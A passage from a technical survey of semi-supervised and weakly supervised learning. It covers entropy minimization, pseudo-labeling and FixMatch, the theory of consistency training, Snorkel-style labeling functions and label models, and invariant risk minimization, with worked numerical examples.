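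With λ = 1, this is the criterion that one common form of self-training optimizes.

In the earlier example, points on a line form two clumps, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 9 and 10. Suppose the classifier's probability of "yes" rises gradually with x, as 1/(1 + e^(b − x)), where b is the boundary.

| Boundary | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.5, inside the left clump | 0.34 |
| 5, in the gap | 0.06 |
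| 20, beyond all the points | below 0.001 |

The entropy penalty is lower when the decision boundary runs through a gap between clumps of data than when it cuts through a clump, which fits the cluster assumption. This is true only if the probability has to change gradually, because a classifier that jumped from 0 to 1 would have almost no entropy wherever its boundary was. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore also penalized abrupt changes.

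The last row shows the danger of rewarding confidence. A boundary at 20 gives every point the same answer, with the highest confidence in the table. A "yes" label at 9.5 lowers that boundary's score by 10.5 units of log-probability. With λ = 1, the entropy of 200 unlabeled points in the two clumps lowers the score of the boundary at 5 by more than that, so the constant answer scores better unless λ is smaller.

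Grandvalet and Bengio chose λ, the weight on the entropy penalty, by checking predictions on held-out labeled examples. In simulations with two overlapping clusters, the penalty lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. They then redrew the classes so that the true boundary cut both clusters in half. A mixture model got steadily worse as they added unlabeled data, but the entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone, because the λ chosen on held-out examples was close to zero.

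They also tried to recognize seven emotions in 375 photographs of faces. Methods that relied on similarity between photographs did badly, with error rates around 63%. The collection had several pictures of each person, so these methods probably matched people instead of expressions. The entropy penalty lowered a better classifier's error rate only from 53.6% to 52.0%, which is within the margin of error.

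### Pseudo-labels and altered copies

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought self-training to deep networks. At each training step, the network labels every unlabeled image with the class it rates most probable, then trains on that pseudo-label. If it rates an image 70% likely to be a seven, the step pushes that figure towards 100%, so Lee regarded the method as equivalent to entropy minimization. The weight on unlabeled images starts at zero and rises slowly, so the network learns from real labels first. With 100 labeled handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 21.9% to 16.2%, though Lee used another 1,000 labeled digits to choose the settings.

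Consistency training teaches a network to give the same output for two altered copies of an input. The simplest version penalizes the squared difference between the two outputs. Because a network's latest output can be unreliable, *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* combines the network's outputs from different stages of training and uses the result as the target.

Whoever chooses the alterations brings in outside knowledge by deciding which differences don't affect the label. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) flipped images from left to right in every data set except the one of house numbers, presumably because most mirrored digits are no longer digits.

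FixMatch combines pseudo-labels with consistency training. Each step uses 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images:

1. Alter the labeled images weakly, by flipping them and shifting them by up to 12.5%, and compute the usual training loss.
2. Alter each unlabeled image weakly and compute the network's probability for every class.
3. If the highest probability is at least 95%, keep that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this step.
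4. Alter the same unlabeled image strongly, for example by rotating it, changing its colors and blanking out a patch.
5. Train the network to give the strongly altered copy the pseudo-label.

The total loss is:

loss on labeled images + (1/448) × Σ [highest probability ≥ 0.95] × (−ln p(pseudo-label | strongly altered copy))

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the network rates the weakly altered copy of a photograph 97% likely to be a cat and the strongly altered copy 60%, the photograph adds −ln 0.60 = 0.51 to the sum. If it rates the weakly altered copy only 80% likely to be a cat, the photograph adds nothing. Few images pass the threshold early in training, so the unlabeled data gains influence gradually without Lee's rising weight.

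The table shows the effect of the threshold on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 labels.

| Threshold | Unlabeled images used | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

The first three columns describe the end of training. A strict threshold still lets some wrong labels through, because a network can be confident and wrong.

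### Results with very few labels

FixMatch set records in 2020. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with the same kinds of alteration.

| Labels | Labels only | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.5% | 11.4% |
| 250 | 41.9% | 5.1% |
| 4,000 | 13.6% | 4.3% |

The results with few labels varied a lot. On one set of 40 labels, changing only the random seed moved the error between 5.5% and 13.3%. With one randomly chosen labeled image per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, depending mainly on which ten images had labels. Labeling ten typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while labeling ten unusual ones gave 10%, which is chance level. Sohn and colleagues identified the typical images using models trained on all the labels, so they did not propose this as a practical way to choose which images to label.

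Two years earlier, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) had shown in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that benchmarks overstated the gains from this kind of method. A typical study hid most of a data set's labels and compared the new method with a network trained only on the examples that kept their labels, but often put little work into tuning that network. Oliver and colleagues gave each 1,000 tuning trials. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, an earlier study had reported that the simplest consistency method cut error from 34.9% to 12.4%. In Oliver and colleagues' test, it cut error from 20.3% to 16.4%.

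They also trained a network on ImageNet, a large labeled collection of photographs, and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. Its error was 12.1%, compared with 13.1% for the best method using unlabeled data. Without the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's, the error was 12.9%. But this approach did not work convincingly for house numbers, so it depends on having a related labeled collection.

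Another problem was that studies of house numbers commonly trained on 1,000 labels but used about 7,000 more to choose settings. A real user would rather train on those extra labels. Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take nearly 20,000 labeled examples. Many of the differences between methods were only about one percentage point.

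### How consistency corrects wrong labels

It isn't obvious why a network should become more accurate than the pseudo-labels it trains on. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that it can under two conditions. Call two images neighbors if an altered copy of one nearly coincides with an altered copy of the other. Expansion means that every sufficiently small set V of images in class i has a large neighborhood N(V) in that class:

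Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min[c × Pᵢ(V), 1]

Pᵢ is the share of class i, and c is the expansion factor. Separation means that only a small share μ of images have an altered copy in another class.

The theorem also requires the initial classifier to mislabel fewer than a third of the images in every class, and c to be greater than 3 for sets up to that size. Training then looks for a classifier that fits the pseudo-labels and answers consistently. The best such classifier has an error of at most:

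[2/(c − 1)] × error of the pseudo-labels + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

If the pseudo-labels are wrong on a share a of some class, c can't count as more than 1/a in this formula.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of cats, the initial classifier labels 100 of them as dogs, c is 6 and μ is 0. A fully consistent classifier gives neighbors the same label. If it keeps v of the wrong labels, it must also label all the neighbors of those v photographs as dogs, and there are at least 6v of them, counting the photographs themselves. At most 100 of these had wrong pseudo-labels, so the classifier contradicts at least 6v − 100 correct ones. Labeling every cat correctly contradicts only the 100 wrong pseudo-labels. Keeping v of them avoids v of those contradictions, so it is worthwhile only if 6v − 100 is at most v, which means v is at most 20. The same count allows at most 20 new mistakes on photographs with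 correct pseudo-labels, so at most 40 cats are mislabeled, which matches the formula.

The guaranteed reduction in errors is more than half only if c is above 5, and it shrinks to zero as c approaches 3.

Training favors the correct class names over swapped ones because the initial errors are limited. With two equally common classes, the true labeling contradicts fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels. Swapping the names contradicts more than two thirds, and calling everything a cat contradicts more than a third. If the initial classifier were wrong about most images in both classes, the same training would favor the swapped names. Wei and colleagues also proved a version without pseudo-labels, which recovers the classes but not their names. It needs a separate rule that every class must receive enough images, because giving every image the same label is perfectly consistent.

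This theorem requires a better starting point than co-training with independent views, where a weak hint was enough, because altered copies of one image are far from independent. Unlike Balcan and colleagues' expansion theorem, it tolerates wrong labels. The survey *Self-Training* describes a result for linear classifiers that also depends on assumptions about the starting point.

Expansion is hard to check because it concerns all the images that could occur, and real training images are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues searched the whole range of images that a generator network could produce, and showed examples of misclassified images with correctly classified neighbors. This makes expansion plausible for generated images, but it doesn't measure c for real ones. Expansion also fails if no alteration connects two parts of a class, such as the English and Spanish course pages.

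### Early errors and constant answers

When the initial labels are too poor, the network learns its own mistakes, as the 1960s pulse sorter could. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that networks trained with simple pseudo-labeling overfit to wrong pseudo-labels, a problem called confirmation bias. They reduced it by training on blends of two images and including a minimum number of labeled images in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias grows as labels become scarcer, and that better pseudo-labels help most early in training.

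In a more extreme failure, the network collapses towards giving every image the same answer. Sohn and colleagues tried FixMatch with weak alterations in place of the strong ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% that a constant answer would score. Real labels don't necessarily prevent this, because a large network can memorize 250 labeled images and still give nearly all the others the same class. When they used strong alterations for both the pseudo-labels and the predictions trained to match them, training broke down early.

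One remedy is a balance term called distribution alignment. It multiplies each class's probability by:

share of the class among the labels / share of the class in the network's recent answers

It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose half the labels are "cat" and half are "dog", but the network has recently given 80% of its probability to "cat" and 20% to "dog". An image rated 60% cat and 40% dog gets 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 for cat and 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1 for dog, or 27% and 73% after rescaling.

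Distribution alignment reduced FixMatch's error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels from 11.4% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, it reduced the error from 50.0% to 40.1%. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without distribution alignment.

The correction assumes that the labeled and unlabeled data have the same class proportions. If 80% of the unlabeled images were cats, it would push correct answers towards "dog". The benchmarks avoid this by using balanced classes and the same number of labels from each. A user looking for rare attacks, as in Canavan and colleagues' data, would have no guarantee that the proportions match.

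### Classes missing from the labeled set

Unlabeled images may also belong to none of the labeled classes. Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognize six kinds of animal and drew the unlabeled images from four CIFAR-10 classes, varying how many of the four were among the six. When the overlap was low, adding unlabeled data could give worse results than using none. Entropy minimization, for example, pushes the network to confidently label a photograph of a truck as an animal. The researchers did not retune the methods for this test, so the harm might be smaller with better settings.

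FixMatch can tolerate some unlabeled images from outside the labeled classes, because it ignores images that the network classifies with low confidence. On STL-10, whose unlabeled images include some from outside its ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.2% with 1,000 labels, compared with 19.9% for training on the labels alone.

### Pretrained networks in 2025

Most of these methods started from an untrained network, but by 2025 users could start from one that had already learned from millions of images. *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the older methods with CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP classified 66.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly without any ImageNet labels, and 74.0% after tuning with 2% of the labels. FixMatch reached 71.5% with 10% of them. The networks had different designs, and CLIP's captions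 had already connected many pictures with names, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of unlabeled data.

CLIP did worse on low-resolution images. Shrinking STL-10's images from 96 to 16 pixels a side lowered its accuracy without labels from 97.4% to 49.3%, and FixMatch remained slightly better on CIFAR-10. But CLIP did much better when the unlabeled data contained classes missing from the labeled data, because its tuning used no unlabeled data. With labels from CIFAR-10 and unlabeled images from CIFAR-100, FixMatch scored 78.9% and the best version of CLIP scored 92.3%.

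In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared tuning pretrained networks on a few labeled images alone with training the same networks using FixMatch and three similar methods, which also use unlabeled images. They chose six tasks that the networks did not already do well, including counting objects and grading eye disease, and picked the settings using seven measures that need no labels. Tuning on the labeled images alone often matched the other methods.

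Zhang and colleagues found that unlabeled data still helped when they returned to plain self-training. They tuned several pretrained networks in different ways, combined the networks' predictions into pseudo-labels and trained one network on those labels. This beat the existing methods on most of the tasks.

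## Weak supervision: combining rules that are each unreliable, 2016 to 2026

FixMatch's designers put their own knowledge into training by choosing alterations that leave a label unchanged. A more direct way is to write rules of thumb for the label itself, such as "a message that asks for a money transfer is probably spam". Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, called such a rule a labeling function. It is a short program that reads an example and either votes for a label or abstains. Each rule may be wrong often and abstain on most examples, so their method, data programming, combines several:

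1. Write labeling functions and run them on unlabeled data.
2. Fit a label model, which estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree and conflict.
3. Use the label model to turn the votes on each example into a probability for each label.
4. Train a final classifier on these probabilistic labels.

The label model is a latent class model like Dawid and Skene's, with programs in place of anaesthetists.

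### Three rules for spam

*The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) lists links, money-transfer requests and the user's contact list as clues to spam. Suppose someone turns these clues into three functions:

- Sender votes "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contacts and "spam" if the sender is on a blocklist.
- Link votes "spam" if the message links to an unfamiliar site and "not spam" if it links only to familiar ones.
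- Money votes "spam" if the message asks for a money transfer and "not spam" if it mentions money without asking for any.

Otherwise, they abstain. The simplest label model assumes that half the messages are spam and that the functions' errors are independent given the label. Function i votes on a share βᵢ of messages, whatever their label, and a share αᵢ of its votes are right. The joint probability of a label and a set of votes is ½ times one factor for each function:

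- βᵢαᵢ if its vote matches the label
- βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if its vote contradicts the label
- 1 − βᵢ if it abstains

Suppose Sender and Link agree on 77% of the examples where both vote, Sender and Money on 68%, and Link and Money on 62%. Under this model, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of the two functions' values of 2α − 1, as it did for classifiers with independent errors. The three products are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. For Sender, (2α − 1)² is 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so its accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 80% for Link and 70% for Money.

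| Message | Sender | Link | Money | Majority vote | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger asks for a fee, unfamiliar link | abstains | spam | spam | spam | 90% |
| Friend sends an unfamiliar link | not spam | spam | abstains | tie | 17% |
| Friend asks for dinner money, unfamiliar link | not spam | spam | spam | spam | 33% |
| Stranger mentions a price | abstains | abstains | not spam | not spam | 30% |
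| Stranger announces a prize | abstains | abstains | abstains | none | 50% |

For the third message, the votes have probability 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028 if it is spam and 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057 if it isn't, so the chance of spam is 0.028 / 0.085 = 33%. The label model's result differs from the majority vote because Sender is much more reliable than the other two rules.

All three functions are designed to vote either way because two functions that could only vote "spam" or abstain would never contradict each other, so this simple model would rate both as perfectly accurate. Ratner and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a function can vote more often on one class than on the other.

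The final classifier uses the words of each message as input. During training, the third message counts as 33% of a spam example and 67% of a legitimate one. If the word "prize" often appears in messages with a high probability of spam, the classifier can recognize the last message as spam too, although no function voted on it.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built Snorkel, a system that carries out all these steps. They wrote 33 functions to find sentences reporting that a chemical causes a disease. All 33 abstained on "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but a neural network trained on the probabilistic labels classified it correctly.

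### Where the supervision enters

These calculations are not specific to spam. If the three functions instead guessed a message's language from its accented letters, its greeting and the sender's country, the same steps would sort the messages by language. Similarly, agreement alone could not choose between "course page" and "English page" for the six web pages. Data programming avoids this problem because a person picks the functions with the target in mind. Ratner and colleagues describe a labeling function as a pattern that the user "wishes to impart" to the model. The rules supply the supervision that hand labels would otherwise provide.

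The author's knowledge also helps exclude the mirror solution. The author wrote each rule to vote for the right label, so the usual assumption that the rules beat chance is easier to believe here than for arbitrary classifiers.

Rules written to detect the same target can also agree about something else. If all three functions tended to vote "spam" on advertising that the user had signed up for, the label model would treat their agreement as evidence that it was spam, and adding more messages would only increase the model's confidence.

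### What the guarantee requires

Ratner and colleagues proved that the error falls with the number of unlabeled examples at the same rate as supervised learning achieves with labeled ones. A simplified version of their theorem assumes at least 2,000 functions, each of which votes on 30% to 50% of examples and is right 80% to 90% of the time. The number of unlabeled examples needed is at most:

(356 / ε²) × ln(m / 3ε)

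Here m is the number of functions, and ε limits both the typical error in the estimated accuracies and, up to a constant, the extra loss of the final classifier. With 2,000 functions, the formula gives about 313,000 examples for ε = 0.1 and 1.35 million for ε = 0.05. Halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many examples with the same number of functions. The full theorem covers any number of functions.

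The theorem requires the functions to beat chance, which the assumed range of accuracies ensures. It also requires a label model that can describe how the votes actually depend on the label and on each other, so users can declare dependencies, for example that one function exists mainly to correct another's mistakes. A second theorem gives the same rate for this case, provided that the votes usually leave little doubt about the label.

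The functions must also overlap, since there is no way to estimate the accuracy of a function that never votes on the same example as another. In a large collection, the overlap can be a small share of the examples. In one application, seven functions looked for interactions between genes in scientific papers, and two or more of them voted on only 0.35% of the candidates, or about 6,000 examples. The final classifier still had an F1 score of 60.8 with data programming, compared with 57.2 when taking the first vote from an ordered list of the same functions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

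Another condition, which is harder to accept, is that once the votes are known, the example's other features give no further information about the label. Taken literally, this means that if every function abstains on a message, its words give no information about whether it is spam. The final classifier then could not have recognized the magnesium sentence from its words. The theorem explains how fast the error falls, but not why the final classifier can do better than the rules that trained it.

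### Functions that copy each other

Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example of an undeclared dependency. Five labeling functions are independent and right 99% of the time, while five others always vote identically and are right half the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate.

This happens because the model has to treat either the copies or the five good functions as coin flips. Five coin flips produce any given set of votes with probability 1/32, so the choice depends on how well the other group agrees. The copies agree on every example, while the good functions agree on only 95% of them.

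Rules written in practice overlap in less obvious ways. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a collaborator who wrote each rule twice, once for the words in a sentence and once for their dictionary forms. The two forms were often the same, and the duplication significantly lowered the system's performance.

Bach and colleagues found a way to detect such dependencies without labels. For each function j, their program minimizes:

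−log P(votes of j | votes of the other functions) + ε × total strength of the dependencies

The probability is a sum over both possible labels because the true one is unknown. If Link's votes help predict Money's votes beyond what the label explains, the program adds a dependency between them. The penalty, whose size ε the user chooses, pushes weak dependencies toward zero, and the program discards any below a threshold.

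If only pairs of functions can depend on each other, the number of unlabeled examples needed to find the dependencies grows as n log n for n functions, although the number of possible pairs grows as n². For 100 functions, the search took 15 seconds, compared with over 40 minutes for fitting a model with all 4,950 possible pairs. On a task with 233 functions for finding disease names, the program found 315 dependencies and raised F1 from 66.3 to 68.9. F1 rose by 1.3 and 0.6 points on two other tasks.

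The guarantee holds only if the votes give enough information about the label and the real dependencies aren't too weak. It can't apply to cases like classifiers A to D, where two different dependencies predicted exactly the same votes. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes another approach, which infers dependencies from the functions' source code and so uses information that the votes don't contain.

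Once the dependencies are known, *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calculates the accuracies directly, without a slow search, using the same formula as in the spam example. The program takes groups of three functions that are independent given the label, solves the three equations for each group, and averages the results for each function. With ten independent functions, each one belongs to 36 groups. If two functions copy each other, the program skips any group containing both. It treats an abstention as a random vote, which cancels out on average.

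The method of Fu and colleagues was on average 170 times faster than earlier methods on simple tasks, with results as good or better. They also assume that the votes are better than chance on average, to exclude the mirror solution.

### Writing rules or labeling by hand

To compare writing labeling functions with labeling by hand, Ratner and colleagues invited 15 researchers, mostly new to Snorkel, to a workshop. It included seven hours of instruction, two and a half of which were for writing functions that find married couples in news articles. Ratner and colleagues compared the resulting classifiers with others that were each trained on about 2,500 labels, or seven hours of crowd workers' labeling.

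The average F1 was 30.4 for the participants and 20.9 for the hand labels. The best participant scored 48.7, and eight of the 14 who wrote functions matched or beat the hand labels. Only about 8% of the candidate pairs were married, so 2,500 random labels contain about 200 positive examples. A rule that looks for words like "husband" finds married pairs directly, which may explain part of the advantage.

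The participants also received a small labeled set for checking their functions, so the process included some ordinary supervision.

On the same task, a larger set of hand labels gave an F1 of 54.2, much better than seven hours' worth. Snorkel also scored 54.2, using 11 functions written by its developers. On the chemical and disease task, Snorkel scored 45.3 and hand labels scored 47.3.

### How often a majority vote is enough

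The label model matters only when votes conflict. If most examples receive a single vote, there are few conflicts to resolve. If each receives many votes from functions that beat chance, a simple majority is usually right. Ratner and colleagues therefore expected the largest gains between these extremes. On chest X-ray reports, with 2.3 votes per example, the label model was 7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. However, the average number of votes is only a rough guide to the gain. A chemistry task and a medical records task both averaged 1.2 votes, but the label model was 0.1 points better on the first and 2.8 points better on the second.

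In *WRENCH*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared more than 120 combinations of methods on 22 data sets with existing labeling functions. On 14 classification tasks, they trained final classifiers on labels from majority voting and from more elaborate label models. Ranked by accuracy or F1, a classifier trained on majority votes was among the top three on seven tasks and first on one.

| Task | Best using majority vote | Best of all methods | Trained on true labels |
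|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in YouTube comments | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| News topics | 88.2 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| Film reviews | 88.5 | 88.9 | 93.3 |
| Commercials in video | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Relations in web text | 86.8 | 88.8 | 95.4 |
| Relations in chemistry papers | 59.4 | 61.6 | 89.8 |
| Married couples in news | 46.3 | 56.5 | not available |

On six of the seven tasks, using the best method instead of majority voting gained at most about two points. The gap to true labels was often larger, and was 28 points on the chemistry papers. Better rules would probably help more there than a better way of combining them. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded that these methods work well only when the rules are reasonably good.

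No label model was consistently best. Without a final classifier, the label model MeTaL averaged 58.4 across the 14 tasks, majority voting 56.9, Dawid and Skene's method 53.4, and Fu and colleagues' method 45.0. Zhang and colleagues recommended trying MeTaL and majority voting first.

Elaborate models had a clearer advantage in a separate test, where the researchers generated labeling functions that were strongly correlated or much more accurate on some kinds of example than on others. Real labeling functions can have both problems. The comparison also depended on labels, because the researchers tuned every method on a labeled validation set, which ranged from 120 examples for YouTube comments to 12,000 for news topics.

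*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) repeated this kind of comparison on tasks chosen to be more realistic, with many classes, rare classes or a need for expert knowledge. It found that weak supervision was useful on these tasks, particularly where hand labeling is too expensive, and that carefully designed labeling functions made it more widely applicable.

### Language models as labeling functions

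Writing good functions takes a lot of work. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (2023) notes that earlier tools for automating this work either learned rules from a small labeled set or asked users to approve suggested ones. Prompts to a language model can also replace the rules. In *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), each function is a prompt, such as a question about whether a message asks for money, and the model's answer becomes the vote. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

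Such votes are unlikely to be independent, because one model produces them all. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (2024) argues that the votes alone may not show all the correlations between prompts, so its method asks the language model how similar the prompts are. This should help find two wordings of one question, but it is less likely to reveal a misconception that affects prompts on different subjects. If a model treats every message from a bank as suspicious, questions about the sender, the tone and the links may all produce "spam" votes on genuine bank notices.

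Language models can also write the rules as code. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-writing models to do this. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) prompts a model with correctly labeled sentences and asks for rules based on keywords or text patterns. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a system that gives the model information about the task and has it write simple rules. The system adds functions based on statistics of the whole collection and on a pretrained model's representation of meaning, so that the votes draw on different kinds of evidence.

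In all these designs, people still define the target, through a description of the task, the wording of a question or a few labeled examples. *SALUS* (2026) applies the same approach to finding errors in benchmarks that pair plain-language questions with the database queries that should answer them. Labels are especially hard to get for this task because finding the wrong pairs takes expert review. *SALUS* uses the output of several language-model agents to build functions that check whether queries return consistent results, have a sound structure and match the intent of the question. A label model then combines the functions' votes into a probability that each pair is correct. The researchers chose these three checks as the signs of a correct query.

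## Invariance across environments and the spurious features it keeps, 2016 to 2026

Outside information can come from the people who write labeling functions, as in weak supervision, or from a record of where each example came from. Researchers call data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country, hospital or year, an environment. A property that correlates with the label in one environment but not in another is probably not what the label means, so a relation that holds in every environment is more likely to be the intended one.

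Hui and Walter compared two populations for a similar reason, but without labels. The methods in this section need the correct label for every training example, so they are not label-free. They show how much a consistency constraint can do under easier conditions. Labels rule out swapped names and features unrelated to the label, such as the language of the web pages, but not spurious features, which correlate with the label in the data at hand. Without labels the problem is harder. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) notes that a bird's body shape and the background behind it are equally useful for describing a photograph, so the photographs alone can't show which is the stable clue.

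### Looking for causes that work everywhere

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to find the causes of a quantity Y among several measured variables. Suppose an experiment changes some of the variables but doesn't interfere with Y itself. The relation between Y and its direct causes then stays the same, while its relation to other variables may change. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

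1. For each subset of the variables, test whether one equation, Y = constant + weighted sum of the subset + error, fits every environment with the same weights and the same distribution of errors.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

The third step makes the method conservative. The true set of causes passes with high probability, so a variable in every passing subset is very likely a cause. The user doesn't need to know what each experiment changed.

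Peters and colleagues applied this to experiments that disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed.

If all environments are identical and the variables follow a joint normal distribution, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method reports no causes. This avoids a false claim, but more observations of the same kind will never enable the method to identify a cause.

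The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which the pixels of a photograph are not. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so twenty variables have about a million subsets.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted to apply the idea to images. Their motivating example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network learns to recognize landscapes and fails on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass isn't stable. The usual practice of mixing the photographs destroys this information.

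A small example shows what they look for. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance v is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best weights for predicting Y.

| Variables used | Weights when v = 10 | Weights when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
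| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the first rule is the same in both environments. A model trained in the ordinary way on the combined data would rely mostly on X₂, which gives smaller errors, and would fail badly wherever something else changed X₂. Invariant causal prediction would reject even the first rule, because the errors in Y have a different variance in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the best prediction stay the same across environments.

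Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation, or summary, of the inputs for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Among such representations, it selects the one with the smallest total error. Minimizing error is necessary because ignoring the inputs when predicting Y is also perfectly invariant, as constant answers were for the two views of a web page.

Finding such a representation exactly is very hard, so they proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimizes:

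Σ over environments [error of Φ + λ × (slope of the error of w × Φ at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the network's output and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If multiplying all the outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there isn't zero, and this adds to the penalty.

### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits, in which they planted a spurious feature:

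1. They labeled digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other.
2. They switched a random 25% of the labels, so that no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time.
3. They colored each image red or green. The color matched the label on 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

Color is thus the better clue during training and a disastrous one afterwards. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

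| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came close to the network that never saw the colors, but it had to give up accuracy on the training data to do so, which no method that only minimizes training error would do. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network whose worst accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, was highest. Labels from the test environment therefore helped to produce the result.

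### How many environments it takes

For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all other environments if there are enough training environments and they differ sufficiently. The number required grows with the number of measurements. Two or three were enough in their experiments, and they left the general question open.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out exactly how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d environmental features, whose averages for each class differ between environments. The program receives a linear mixture of all of them. If there are more than d environments, the best solution under IRM's constraint uses only the invariant features. With d or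 fewer, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best one that uses only invariant features.

Suppose the environmental features are greenness and cloudiness, each measured with random noise of variance 1. The numbers below are their averages for photographs of cows, and the averages for camels are the same with the opposite sign.

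| Country | Greenness | Cloudiness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Third | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The sum of the two features is stable between the first two countries, although neither feature is stable alone. A positive sum indicates a cow with about 80% accuracy in both countries, and the best weight for the sum is the same. Training IRM on these two countries therefore does not rule out the sum. In the third country, the same rule is right only 20% of the time, so including that country in training would rule it out.

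Each environment generally adds one equation that a combination of d features must satisfy, and d unknowns can usually satisfy d equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited examples from every environment, so the failure isn't due to a shortage of data. By their count, the colored digits were an easy case, with one spurious feature and two environments. They expected images to have far more environmental features than there are environments available. They also proved that, if the environmental features are informative enough, a rule using only those features can satisfy the constraint and do better in training than the best invariant rule.

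Their result for nonlinear networks is more pessimistic. They constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs resembling the training environments and all features on other inputs. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the constants in the theorem, it departs from the invariant predictor on at most about 4 in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment sufficiently far from the training ones, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training on almost every input. If the spurious correlations are strongly reversed there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

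This theorem shows that the IRM objective doesn't distinguish such a predictor from a good one, but it doesn't show that training a network would produce such a predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the full range of possible ones, ordinary training should do just as well as IRM.

### Where the practical version goes wrong

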